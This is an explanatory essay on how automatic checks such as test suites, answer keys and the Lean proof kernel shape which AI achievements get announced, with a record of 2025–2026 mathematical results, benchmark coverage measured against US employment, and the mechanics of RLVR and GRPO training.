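# Why coding and formal mathematics dominate announced AI breakthroughs

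## What is an automatic check, and which AI milestones relied on one before 2025?

An automatic check is a procedure that a computer runs, without human judgement, to decide whether an answer is correct. Programming and mathematics have many such checks, and most of the AI achievements that companies and researchers have announced since 2024 come from those two fields. A computer can check whether a program produces the right output, or whether a proof written in a precise enough language follows from the rules of logic. Far fewer automatic checks exist for medical advice, teaching and management. The pattern could reflect what AI is good at, what people measure, or what they choose to announce, and telling these apart requires knowing how the checks work.

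### Tests, answer keys and proofs

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a function named `incr_list`, which has to take a list of numbers and return it with every number raised by one. The instructions include two worked examples: 1, 2, 3 must become 2, 3, 4, and a longer list ending in 0, 123 must become one ending in 1, 124. A computer can run any candidate function on both lists and compare the results with the expected answers, so a function that raises only the first number fails.

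A test suite is a set of small programs that run a piece of code and report whether it behaves as expected. Nobody has to read the code, and programs written in different ways can pass if they do the same job. Comparing a model's code word for word with a reference solution handles this variation poorly. Chen and colleagues found that wrong programs often resembled the reference more closely than correct ones did. However, tests can also pass wrong code. A function that merely stored the two expected answers would pass both tests above, and when *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added more tests to a well-known set of coding problems, almost every model's score fell.

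Competition mathematics usually relies on an answer key. For example, a model might have to count the whole numbers from 1 to 1,000 that are divisible by neither 2 nor 5. A computer can instantly compare the model's final number with the correct answer, 400. This check ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess scores as well as a derivation. It also requires someone to have worked out the answer beforehand. The essay *Rethinking Verifiability* distinguishes coding tasks that come with their own tests from problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a school competition. It argues that without the key, verifying an answer to one of those problems is almost as hard as finding it.

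Much of mathematics has no final number to compare, only a proof. A proof assistant is software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language, and Lean is the one that AI researchers use most. A theorem can take one line:

`example : 1 + 1 = 2 := by decide`

The statement is to the left of the `:=` and the proof is to the right. Here the proof tells Lean to check the statement by calculation, and Lean accepts it. If the statement is `1 ≠ 1` instead, Lean returns an error because the calculation gives false. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, includes both examples. Mathematicians use the word "formalisation" for rewriting a statement or proof in such a language.

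### How Lean accepts or rejects a proof

The verdict comes from a small program at Lean's centre, the kernel. Hubert, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning*, illustrate its work with a very modest theorem: if P and Q are both true, then Q and P are both true. In Lean a statement is a "type", roughly a description of what would count as a proof of it, and a proof is an object that fits the description. A proof of "P and Q" is a pair, with a proof of P first and a proof of Q second. To prove the theorem one therefore needs a function that takes such a pair and returns it in reverse order:

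`fun P Q ⟨hp, hq⟩ ↦ ⟨hq, hp⟩`

The kernel computes the type of this object and accepts the proof because the type matches the statement. If the author had forgotten to swap the pair, the kernel would have found a proof of P where the statement requires a proof of Q, and rejected the whole proof.

People rarely write proof objects by hand. They use tactics, small programs that build the proof object step by step, and an AI model can supply tactics too. The Lean Language Reference explains that tactics can be complicated and full of bugs without endangering the result, because the kernel checks whatever they produce. *What is the kernel?*, an introduction to Lean's internals, calls this arrangement the de Bruijn criterion, under which someone who trusts the small checker can believe a proof without trusting the large programs that searched for it. The kernel is small enough for outsiders to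 write their own version. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) presents one that runs 20 to 50 percent slower than the original and can verify all of mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics.

A proof can pass the check and still depend on an unfinished earlier result, with the placeholder `sorry` in place of the argument, or on an extra axiom that somebody slipped in. A command that lists the axioms behind a theorem reveals both. The Lean Language Reference counts unreviewed AI output among untrusted sources. For proofs from such sources, a further tool confirms that the submitted theorem is exactly the one set and can check the proof with several independently written kernels. No kernel can determine whether the formal statement says what its author intended.

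### Checkability as a matter of degree

Most tasks have no check as clear as this one. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, an essay on why some tasks are easier to check than to do, lists five properties that make a task easy to check. People agree on what a good solution is, a check takes seconds, a computer can check many solutions at once, the result closely tracks real quality, and the check can rank solutions instead of only passing or failing them. A task may have only some of these properties, and even `incr_list` lacks the last because its check can't rank solutions.

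Plenty of office work can be partly checked automatically. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) calls this work "semi-verifiable". If an AI assistant moves a meeting and writes to the people affected, a computer can confirm that the calendar entry changed, but whether the message was tactful is a matter of judgement.

For the part that needs judgement, graders often use a rubric, a written list of criteria by which a person or a model grades open-ended work. OpenAI's HealthBench, for example, uses rubrics to test models on medical conversations. Each criterion carries a positive or negative number of points, and the grader marks it as met or not met, as *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), 262 physicians wrote the rubrics, which contain 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations, and an AI model does the grading. A rubric replaces a vague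 question, such as whether the advice is good, with many narrow ones, but a person or a model still has to judge each one. *MeditronFO* (2026) examined 29,511 such judgements. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, physicians scored 0.672 against their colleagues' verdicts, and an AI grader scored 0.698. By this measure the AI grader was no worse than the physicians, but both fell well short of perfect agreement.

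Without a rubric, an expert has to read the work and judge it. This is slow, and checking every claim in an essay can take longer than writing it. Checking is slower still when the only way to do it is to wait and see what happens. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a diet of bison and broccoli, which anyone can propose in a sentence but which would take years to test for health benefits.

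A checkable task is one whose result an automatic check can grade. Researchers often call an area made up of such tasks a "verifiable domain". A hard-to-check task is one whose result needs expert judgement, or whose value becomes clear only after a long time. The boundary is blurred, and it moves because writing an answer key or a good test suite makes a hard-to-check task checkable.

AI developers use checks both to measure models and to improve them. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, often billions of them, to bring its outputs closer to what the developers want. In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error. Each attempt receives a numerical score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In chess, the reward can be as simple as 1 for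 a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss, as in *Diversifying AI* (2023), a study of a chess program.

### Milestones before 2025

The first of these milestones were in board games, where the rules determine who has won. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using a method of judging positions that people had largely built by hand. In 2016 AlphaGo, from the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the history of Go, by four games to one. The losing side resigned in all five games, so its concession settled each result before the score was counted.

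*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) described AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that began with random moves and no knowledge beyond the rules. Those rules provided the automatic check during training, so nobody had to grade the games. AlphaZero played both sides of a game and scored the final position as a win, draw or loss. It then adjusted its network so that its forecasts came closer to the actual result and its choice of moves closer to what its search had favoured, and played again with the improved network. In chess, it overtook Stockfish, a leading program, after four hours of training on about 5,000 of Google's specialised chips, and it lost none of their 100 games.

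Predicted protein structures are checked against laboratory measurements rather than a set of rules. A protein is a chain of small molecules that folds into a particular shape, and predicting the shape from the chain had been an open problem for half a century. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues (2021), in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction*, recount how scientists set up a contest named CASP in 1994, after suspicions that some reported successes were "predictions" of structures already known. The organisers give teams chains whose structures nobody has published, and assessors compare the teams' models with the laboratory results without knowing which team made each model.

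To calculate the main score, a computer lays the predicted structure over the measured one, finds the percentage of matching atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of each other (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and averages the four percentages. A score around 20 is close to random, and a model that scores above 95 is as accurate as one built from experimental data. In 2020 DeepMind's AlphaFold2 reached a median of 92.4. One assessor remarked that the team had either nearly solved the problem "or they cheated somehow", so Lupas and colleagues entered a protein whose structure they had failed to work out from their own measurements for almost a decade. AlphaFold2's model was good enough to solve it. The test is convincing and the comparison is automatic, but it needs a measured structure to compare against. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper,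 Evans and colleagues, 2021) put the work of determining a single structure at months to years.

For language models that write code, researchers built benchmarks around test suites. One early set, MBPP, has 974 problems for beginners. HumanEval, which Chen and colleagues released in 2021, has 164 hand-written ones with an average of 7.7 tests each, and a solution counts only if it passes all of its tests, as *Text-to-Code Generation with Modality-relative Pre-training* (2024) notes in describing both sets. The usual score is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. The researchers generate n attempts at a problem, count the c that pass, and calculate

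$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

before averaging over all problems. The fraction is the share of possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. With 20 successes in 200 attempts, pass@1 is 10 percent and pass@10 about 66 percent. OpenAI's Codex model solved 28.8 percent of HumanEval at the first attempt, where its predecessor GPT-3 had solved none, and 70.2 percent when it had 100 attempts at each problem. A test suite makes even an unreliable model useful, because the computer can throw the failures away.

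AlphaProof learned the way AlphaZero did, with Lean's kernel checking its proofs. Hubert and colleagues used a language model to translate about a million mathematics problems written in ordinary language into some 80 million Lean statements, which AlphaProof then tried to prove or disprove. Only the proofs and disproofs that Lean verified went back into training. Each step reduced the reward by one point, so shorter proofs scored better. Even a mistranslated problem was useful, because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove it.

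Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (July 2024) reported results on that year's problems from the Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school students. AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, and a companion system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved a fourth. Together they earned 28 of 42 points, one short of gold. Some solutions took up to three days, while contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours.

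The central check was automatic, but people did work before and after it. Experts formalised the five problems outside geometry by hand, though they failed to formalise one of them on the first day. Lean's kernel verified AlphaProof's three proofs, and then two mathematicians, Timothy Gowers and Joseph Myers, awarded them full marks under the contest's rules. Luong and Lockhart (2025) reported the next medal a year later in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*. Epoch AI's *AI in math*, a running record of results, includes a September 2026 benchmark of 68 problems that no mathematician had solved.

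### Three claims to keep apart

A list of milestones chosen because they had automatic checks can't show that AI advances only where such checks exist. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in 2022, became popular for its conversation, which no automatic check can grade.

The remark that AI's breakthroughs come in code and mathematics combines three claims: that AI is better at checkable tasks than at hard-to-check ones, that researchers test AI more on checkable tasks, and that companies and researchers announce results on checkable tasks more often. Any of these could be true without the others. If a model drafted contracts exactly as well as it programmed, but there were fifty benchmarks for programming and none for contracts, published results would show progress only in programming. Even if benchmarks covered both equally, a company might still prefer to announce the proof of a famous conjecture.

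*Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* proposes that the easier a task is to check, the easier it is to train AI to do it. As support, it cites the fact that most AI benchmarks are easy to check and that models have solved them so far. The essay also says that a benchmark lacking most of its five properties of checkable tasks would struggle to become popular. If that is right, the solved benchmarks are poor evidence about hard-to-check work, because they have included very little of it.

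## How much of the announced progress rests on automatic checks?

Most of the famous AI results of 2026 passed an automatic check, usually in Lean. But people graded several of the others, and more than half of the results in the largest release had no complete machine-checked proof. Benchmarks are also weighted towards programming, but how heavily depends on what they are compared with.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

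The table lists prominent results from both years. Two of them, a robot and a theory of gravity, come from outside code and mathematics. The table is a selection, so its proportions can't be used to measure AI as a whole.

| Date | Result | Announced by | What checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | AlphaEvolve multiplies two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than Strassen's 1969 method | Google DeepMind | A program that scored each candidate |
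| July 2025 | Gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Google DeepMind and OpenAI | Human graders |
| 2026 | Passing grades on seven of ten First Proof problems | First Proof | 30 mathematicians |
| 19 July 2026 | Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | A calculation anyone can repeat |
| 28 July 2026 | Attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme | Anthropic | HAWK's designers, who withdrew it |
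| 1 August 2026 | Ten results in mathematics and theoretical computer science | OpenAI | Lean |
| 8 September 2026 | Breakdown of the Navier–Stokes equations under an external force | OpenAI | Lean |
| 6 October 2026 | Results on 372 open problems | OpenAI | Lean, for 42 percent |
| 6 October 2026 | Proof of the Unique Games Conjecture | OpenAI | Lean |
| 10 November 2026 | Humanoid robot picks and packs car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines | Google DeepMind | Share of successful attempts (96 percent) |
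| 20 November 2026 | Proof of the Riemann hypothesis | Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | Lean |
| 23 November 2026 | Proof that VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Lean |
| 25 November 2026 | Candidate quantum theory of gravity | Venkatesa Chandrasekaran of Stanford | No automatic check |

AlphaEvolve, in which a language model proposes programs and a scorer keeps the best, relied on automatic scoring throughout. Not all the Olympiad medals depended on automatic checks. In 2024, AlphaProof wrote its proofs in Lean, which checks them automatically. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts that several models solved five of the six problems a year later. Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's models wrote those solutions in ordinary mathematical prose, and the Olympiad's coordinators marked Google DeepMind's while former medallists marked OpenAI's.

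First Proof, which sets difficult mathematical problems for AI, also relies on people. Johnson reports in *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* that 30 mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers of four AI systems. For seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer passed. Grading this way is slow and expensive. But mathematicians usually agree on whether a finished proof is correct, so their grades are probably more reliable than the physicians' judgements on medical conversations.

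In several of the 2026 results, Lean was used only at the end. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's account of its ten August results, in which the model found the arguments, people prepared manuscripts with its help, and the model then formalised the results. Lean therefore certified these proofs without guiding the search for them, whereas AlphaProof had access to Lean's results while it searched. The programmer Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI reported a cost of less than $2,000 per problem but not how many problems it had paid to attempt and failed to solve.

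A few days earlier, Anthropic had reported that its model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the key strength of HAWK, a candidate for a US digital signature standard. HAWK's designers withdrew the scheme the next day, which is fairly convincing evidence that the attack held up under human review.

### What OpenAI proved about Navier–Stokes

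The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a smooth three-dimensional flow that obeys them can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof, produced by an internal system, that such a flow can develop a singularity in finite time. Roughly, this means the speed at some point grows without limit, which no real fluid can do.

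The official Navier-Stokes problem can be settled by proving any one of several statements. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* quotes OpenAI as saying it established two of them, "C" and "D". In the proof, a fluid initially at rest moves smoothly at first and then breaks down. GPT-6 Astra, another OpenAI model, took a further 17 hours to formalise and verify the argument. OpenAI said it did not intend to claim the prize.

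Statement C allows an external force to act on the fluid, and the proof needs one. Most specialists had been trying to make the equations break down without a force. Howlett reports in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot work without the force. The mathematician Luis Silvestre told him that the Clay problem was settled but the main problem was not.

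The proof also built on human work. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had shown how to build a force that triggers a breakdown. On 7 September, two other mathematicians, working with AI, used that method to show that the equations for a frictionless fluid can break down. OpenAI finished the proof for the Navier–Stokes equations less than a day later.

In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a claimed solution to the version without an external force (Pagel 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). If it is correct, it is stronger than OpenAI's result, because the equations break down with nothing external driving the fluid.

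### The October release and the proofs of November

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems, out of about 4,000 it had given its model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examined the release four days later. OpenAI counted 63 percent of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27 percent as solved in special cases. About 156 of the 372 (42 percent) came with complete Lean proofs. For the other 216 or so, readers had to trust or check a written argument. OpenAI had already withdrawn three proofs, and 14 others had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal in frontier mathematics.

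Some of the most important results did have a formal proof. One concerned the zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers occur. All the zeros in question lie in a vertical strip, and under the Riemann hypothesis they lie on its centre line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in thin regions along the strip's edges, which narrow farther up the strip. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8, which by symmetry rules out zeros in an eighth of the strip on each side. The written proof is 199 pages long, but the formal statement of the theorem takes nine lines and uses the standard definition of the zeta function in Lean's library, so a reader can check fairly quickly what Lean verified.

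The support was less direct for a 62-page paper on Hilbert's tenth problem, which deals with whether an algorithm can decide, for every equation built from whole numbers and unknowns by addition and multiplication, if it has a solution in fractions. The proof depends on two other new results from the same release, and nobody had confirmed either when Leech and colleagues wrote.

*The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) discusses the proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which came with a Lean version. The proof implies that for many optimisation problems, finding an answer even slightly better than the standard approximations is as hard as solving the notoriously difficult NP-hard problems. Aaronson, a computer scientist, knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but he expected some to follow if mathematicians came to understand the new ideas.

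Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with Anthropic's Claude, followed on 20 November. His announcement was four pages long, and the Lean proof is 17 million lines long. As Pagel describes it, the system works much like a research team. It draws on published mathematics, proposes a strategy, splits the problem into smaller claims and runs many attempts in parallel, while some agents supervise others and abandon dead ends. No person has read the whole Lean proof, so confidence in the result comes almost entirely from Lean's check.

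Three days later Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP, also with Lean versions, as Aaronson reported in his November post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic counterpart of the conjecture P ≠ NP and concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square table of numbers. The proofs establish that no method can compute the permanent over ordinary numbers using a number of additions and multiplications that grows only polynomially with the size of the table.

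The two results from other fields differ sharply in how easy they are to check. Google DeepMind described the robot in its November announcement, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. The robot's task is close to checkable without a test suite or a proof, because a car part is either in the right place or not. The theory of gravity, which Chandrasekaran developed over months with GPT-6 Astra, is far harder to check. It offers a way to reconcile quantum theory with general relativity. Lean could confirm that its equations follow from its assumptions, but only physicists and experiments can establish whether it describes the world.

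### Counting from a fixed list of problems

Announcements include only the results people chose to announce. Starting with a list of open problems and checking which have been solved partly avoids this bias. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most mentioned, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during the wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025 combined, when the most in any single year was four.

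Papers mention a problem for reasons that have little to do with AI companies or Lean, so a company could not have produced this ranking by picking obscure problems that suited its model. But the ranking includes only mathematics, so it doesn't measure whether AI advanced more there than in law or medicine.

Pagel counted separately, using Wikipedia's page of unsolved problems. She found about three solutions a year from 2015 to 2025, none of them with AI, and 13 in 2026, all with AI. Wikipedia had listed ten of those 13 when she wrote. Her total is lower than djbinder's, as one would expect from a different list, but the jump in 2026 is equally clear.

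*How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), a note from August, had been more cautious. It considered older lists of problems, such as Hilbert's problems, the Millennium Prize Problems and the mathematician Ben Green's 100 open problems, and judged that discovery in mathematics had probably sped up but was hard to benchmark. The number of new papers had doubled in some areas in under a year, but that does not measure their value. The largest results came after that note, and djbinder's count removes much of the doubt about whether important problems are being solved faster.

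The same note also gives figures for software security, where AI systems look for flaws in code. AI found most of the additional flaws disclosed in 2026 in cURL and OpenSSL, two widely used software projects. For Firefox and Microsoft's products, reports that credit AI make up only a small share of the increase. Databases of flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly than databases of known flaws, so AI can evidently find more flaws without a matching rise in the number that attackers exploit.

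djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. The idea matters here because a counterexample is often much easier to check than a proof. The Jacobian conjecture, for instance, held that a certain kind of map built from polynomials always has a polynomial inverse. The maps in question are those whose Jacobian determinant, a measure of how much a map stretches space near a point, is a non-zero constant. To confirm a counterexample, a computer can multiply out the determinant and then find that the map sends two different points to the same place. A proof that the conjecture held would have had to cover every possible map.

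Counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the past decade. The share was similar in the October release, where Leech and colleagues counted 78 counterexamples among the 372 problems, or 21 percent. If counterexamples had dominated, the results might have reflected little more than search with a quick test at the end.

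### Successes without a count of attempts

The mathematician Terence Tao observed in a 2026 lecture that companies announce successes and keep quiet about failures. Adamczewski and Bloom build on this in *FrontierMath Erdős*, where they call announced solutions "a numerator without a denominator". Often, it is also unknown how much the work cost, how much mathematicians steered the model, and how much of a solution was already in the literature.

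One benchmark measures success rates on a set of problems fixed in advance. Bloom chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 open ones on a website devoted to questions by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each of five AI models had a budget of $300 per problem and had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean without human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3 percent), and the others solved none.

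The results in OpenAI's October release cover 372 of about 4,000 problems, or a little over 9 percent, while Leech and colleagues cite a rate of 45 percent from an earlier OpenAI announcement. They estimate that an average October result cost very roughly $100 to $1,000 in computing, so the budgets were not wildly different from Adamczewski and Bloom's. The success rates still aren't directly comparable, because the problems differed and *FrontierMath Erdős* required a Lean proof every time. But they do show that a model can solve hundreds of problems and still fail on the great majority of those it attempts.

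Some collections of open problems also favor questions whose answers can be checked automatically. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* includes a set of unsolved problems, each with a program, called a "verifier", written to check any proposed answer. One task is to find a Hadamard matrix of order 668, a square grid of 668 rows in which every entry is 1 or −1. Multiplying any two different rows entry by entry and adding up the products must give zero. Finding such a grid is an open problem, but a computer can check a proposed one in moments. The set excludes questions whose answer would be a new theory or a better definition, however important they are.

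### The benchmarks that developers adopt

Model developers also announce progress through benchmark scores. Deveci and Ataman (2025), in *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking*, collected 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had used in official reports on their models. They sorted these into seven types: commonsense and logic, mathematics, programming, reading comprehension, general knowledge, multimodal reasoning (which combines text with images or video), and abilities particular to language models, such as using tools and following instructions.

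After 2023 the developers adopted many more benchmarks in mathematics and programming. They also adopted more in general knowledge, multimodal reasoning and the language-model group, but no new ones in reading comprehension or commonsense. Testing therefore grew in several areas besides code and mathematics, while developers dropped some older kinds of test.

Tests in subjects outside mathematics can also be checked automatically. MMLU, a well-known general-knowledge benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law and medicine. A computer grades the answers against a key. Sorting benchmarks by subject, as Deveci and Ataman do, will therefore understate how much of the testing depends on automatic checks. A high score on MMLU's law questions also doesn't show how well the model would advise a client.

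In their data, at least one model had passed 80 percent on 27 of the 52 benchmarks. Most of these tested mathematics, general knowledge, reading or commonsense, and few programming benchmarks had reached that level, which also counts against the idea that models master programming benchmarks first. A benchmark's age seems to matter a great deal. Of the 25 benchmarks on which no model had passed 80 percent, 15 dated from 2025 and eight from 2024. Developers tend to stop using a benchmark once their models do well on it, so programming scores may have looked low partly because the programming tests were new.

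### Agent benchmarks and the US labour market

The most detailed comparison with ordinary work is *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026). It compares 43 benchmarks for AI agents, containing 72,342 tasks in total, with all 1,016 occupations in O\*NET, a US government database of what people do at work. AI agents are systems that carry out a task in several steps, for example by browsing the web or operating a computer.

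O\*NET groups occupations into 23 job families, such as management or legal work. It also describes activities shared across occupations, such as getting information, which the study calls skills. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 each task's instructions and the list of job families and occupations, and had it name every one the task involved. They did the same for skills. A task could count in several fields, and 77.1 percent did.

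Many tasks within a benchmark resemble one another, so the researchers processed only 10,288 of the 72,342. They took tasks from each large benchmark in batches of five until further batches added almost no new fields or skills. GPT-5 found a valid field for 91.2 percent of the selected tasks and a valid skill for 95.5 percent.

People then checked a sample of the model's choices, though the paper gives two slightly different accounts of this step. In the main text, two annotators examined 90 random tasks, and agreement was 90.9 percent for fields and 89.3 percent for skills. In the appendix, three graduate students examined 20 tasks from each benchmark and agreed with the model on 92 and 93 percent. Either way, the error rate is around one in ten, which is tolerable for measuring large differences between fields but too high for small ones. The errors were often understandable. For example,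 "Build a music recommendation system" could belong to media because of its subject, or to computing because it requires programming.

The differences turned out to be large. The tasks cluster heavily in O\*NET's "computer and mathematical" family, which is mainly programming in these benchmarks. By the study's count this family accounts for 7.6 percent of US employment. Three other fields received very little attention, although most of their work takes place on a computer:

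| Field | Share of its work that is digital | Share of benchmark examples |
|---|---|---|
| Management | 88% | 1.4% |
| Legal | 70% | 0.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 71% | 0.7% |

The percentages in the last column are shares of 19,179 examples, which is more than the number of sampled tasks, presumably because a task counts once in each field it involves. Legal work had about 60 of these examples. To estimate how digital each field is, the researchers had a language model label O\*NET's task descriptions as digital or physical and weighted the results by employment. The labels are approximate, but a lack of computer work clearly can't explain why management gets so few tests.

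The skills that benchmarks test show a similar imbalance. Many tasks involve getting information or working with computers, which account for 3.1 and 2.4 percent of employment, weighted by how important each skill is to each job. Very few involve dealing with other people, which is part of almost every job. Wang and colleagues attribute this concentration to convenience, including how easily a computer can verify the results. That explanation is plausible, but they classified tasks by field and skill and did not measure how each benchmark grades its answers.

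A benchmark can cover a broad range of work with relatively few tasks. GDPval, an OpenAI benchmark of professional work, covers 47.8 percent of the job families with 220 tasks, while SWE-bench, which draws on real software repairs, covers 13 percent with 2,294 tasks.

The study also estimated how complex a task agents can finish on their own. The researchers split records of agents' work into steps, counted them, and looked for the highest count at which agents still succeeded often enough. Outside computing, business and office work, few tasks were complex enough to show where that limit was. Software engineering was the most tested field and had plentiful data, but it was evidently not the field where agents could work most independently. Their success there fell sharply as tasks became more complex, while they coped better with complex design tasks.

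### How over-represented is programming?

A field is over-represented when its share of benchmarks or announcements exceeds its share of a stated baseline, such as employment. Dividing the first share by the second gives a ratio, and anything above 1 means over-representation. In the study by Wang and colleagues, the eight benchmarks in the software engineering category supplied 2,572 of the 10,288 sampled tasks, which is 25 percent. With the employment figure of 7.6 percent, the ratio is

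$$\frac{2{,}572/10{,}288}{0.076} \approx 3.3$$

This is an approximation, because the benchmark category and the job family don't match exactly. A web-browsing task can involve computing, and a task in a software benchmark can belong to another field. The ratio also depends on what one counts. Software engineering accounts for 34 percent of all 72,342 tasks, which raises the ratio to 4.5, but a single benchmark, ColBench, supplies 20,020 of those tasks. If each benchmark is counted once, software engineering has eight of the 43, or 19 percent, and the ratio is 2.4. Programming is over-represented by all three counts, but any figure for how much should include the method used.

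The ratio falls if the baseline is wages, because programmers earn more than the average worker. Wang and colleagues estimated each occupation's share of the country's pay by multiplying its median salary by its number of workers. If computing jobs paid twice the average, their share of wages would be about 15 percent and the ratio would drop from 3.3 to about 1.6. Computing would still be over-represented unless its jobs paid more than three times the average, which they do not. Management is even more under-represented relative to wages, because managers are also well paid and have hardly any benchmark tasks.

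Using what people do with AI as the baseline can reverse the verdict on whether programming is over-represented in benchmarks. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?*, sorted millions of conversations with Claude into O\*NET's categories and placed 37.2 percent of them in computing and mathematics. A 25 percent share of benchmark tasks then gives a ratio of 0.7, so programming would be slightly under-represented. ChatGPT had different users, and Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that only 4.2 percent of messages to it concerned programming, which gives a ratio of about 6.

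Employment is the better baseline for judging whether benchmarks show what AI could do across the economy, while usage is better for judging whether they show current users what to expect. But usage depends partly on what AI already does well. If a model is poor at legal work, lawyers will use it less, so a benchmark that matched current usage would include few legal tasks and be slow to detect any improvement in them.

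## Why does training work best where answers can be checked?

The automatic checks that grade benchmarks can also train models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a model attempts tasks, an automatic check scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Willison quotes a December 2025 review in which OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy considered RLVR the major new stage of training that year. RLVR needs tasks that can be checked automatically, which gives programming and mathematics an advantage over fields such as management. Programming and mathematics also benefit from plentiful training data and a great deal of attention from developers.

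### How a model learns from a check

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and picks each one at random according to probabilities it calculates, so it usually answers the same question differently each time. RLVR uses this variation by having the model attempt a question several times. A computer checks and scores each attempt, then compares each score with the group's average. Training makes the above-average attempts more likely and the others less likely, then moves on to new questions.

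Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, write the objective as an average score:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P,\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[\,r(x,y)\,\big]$$

Here θ stands for the numbers in the model that training can change, x for a question drawn from the training distribution P, y for the model's answer, and r(x, y) for that answer's score. If a pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, J is the expected share of attempts that pass.

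A question has far too many possible answers for anyone to calculate this average exactly, so developers work from samples. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a widely used way of doing so, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For a group of G attempts with scores r₁ to r_G, the "advantage" of attempt i is

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

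If two of eight attempts pass, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation, which measures how far the scores spread, is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. A pass has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a failure has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. Only the relative differences between scores matter, so the advantages are the same whether wrong answers score 0, as in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), or −1, as in *DAPO* (2025), a training recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University.

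Every token in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. If the model makes a mistake but still reaches the right answer, training reinforces the mistake too. Over many attempts this should partly even out, because mistakes lead to wrong answers more often than to right ones.

The adjustment in each update is deliberately limited. For each token, let ρ be its probability under the adjusted model divided by its probability when the model wrote the attempt. GRPO maximises the average over tokens of

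$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

and usually subtracts a penalty for drifting too far from an earlier version of the model. The "clip" function keeps ρ within the stated limits. With ε at its usual value of 0.2, raising a successful token's probability by more than a fifth brings no further benefit. This is a tight limit for unlikely tokens. One with a probability of 1 percent can rise only to 1.2 percent, while one at 90 percent has no effective limit. *DAPO* therefore raises the upper limit to 1.28, which leaves more room for unusual approaches, and drops the drift penalty altogether.

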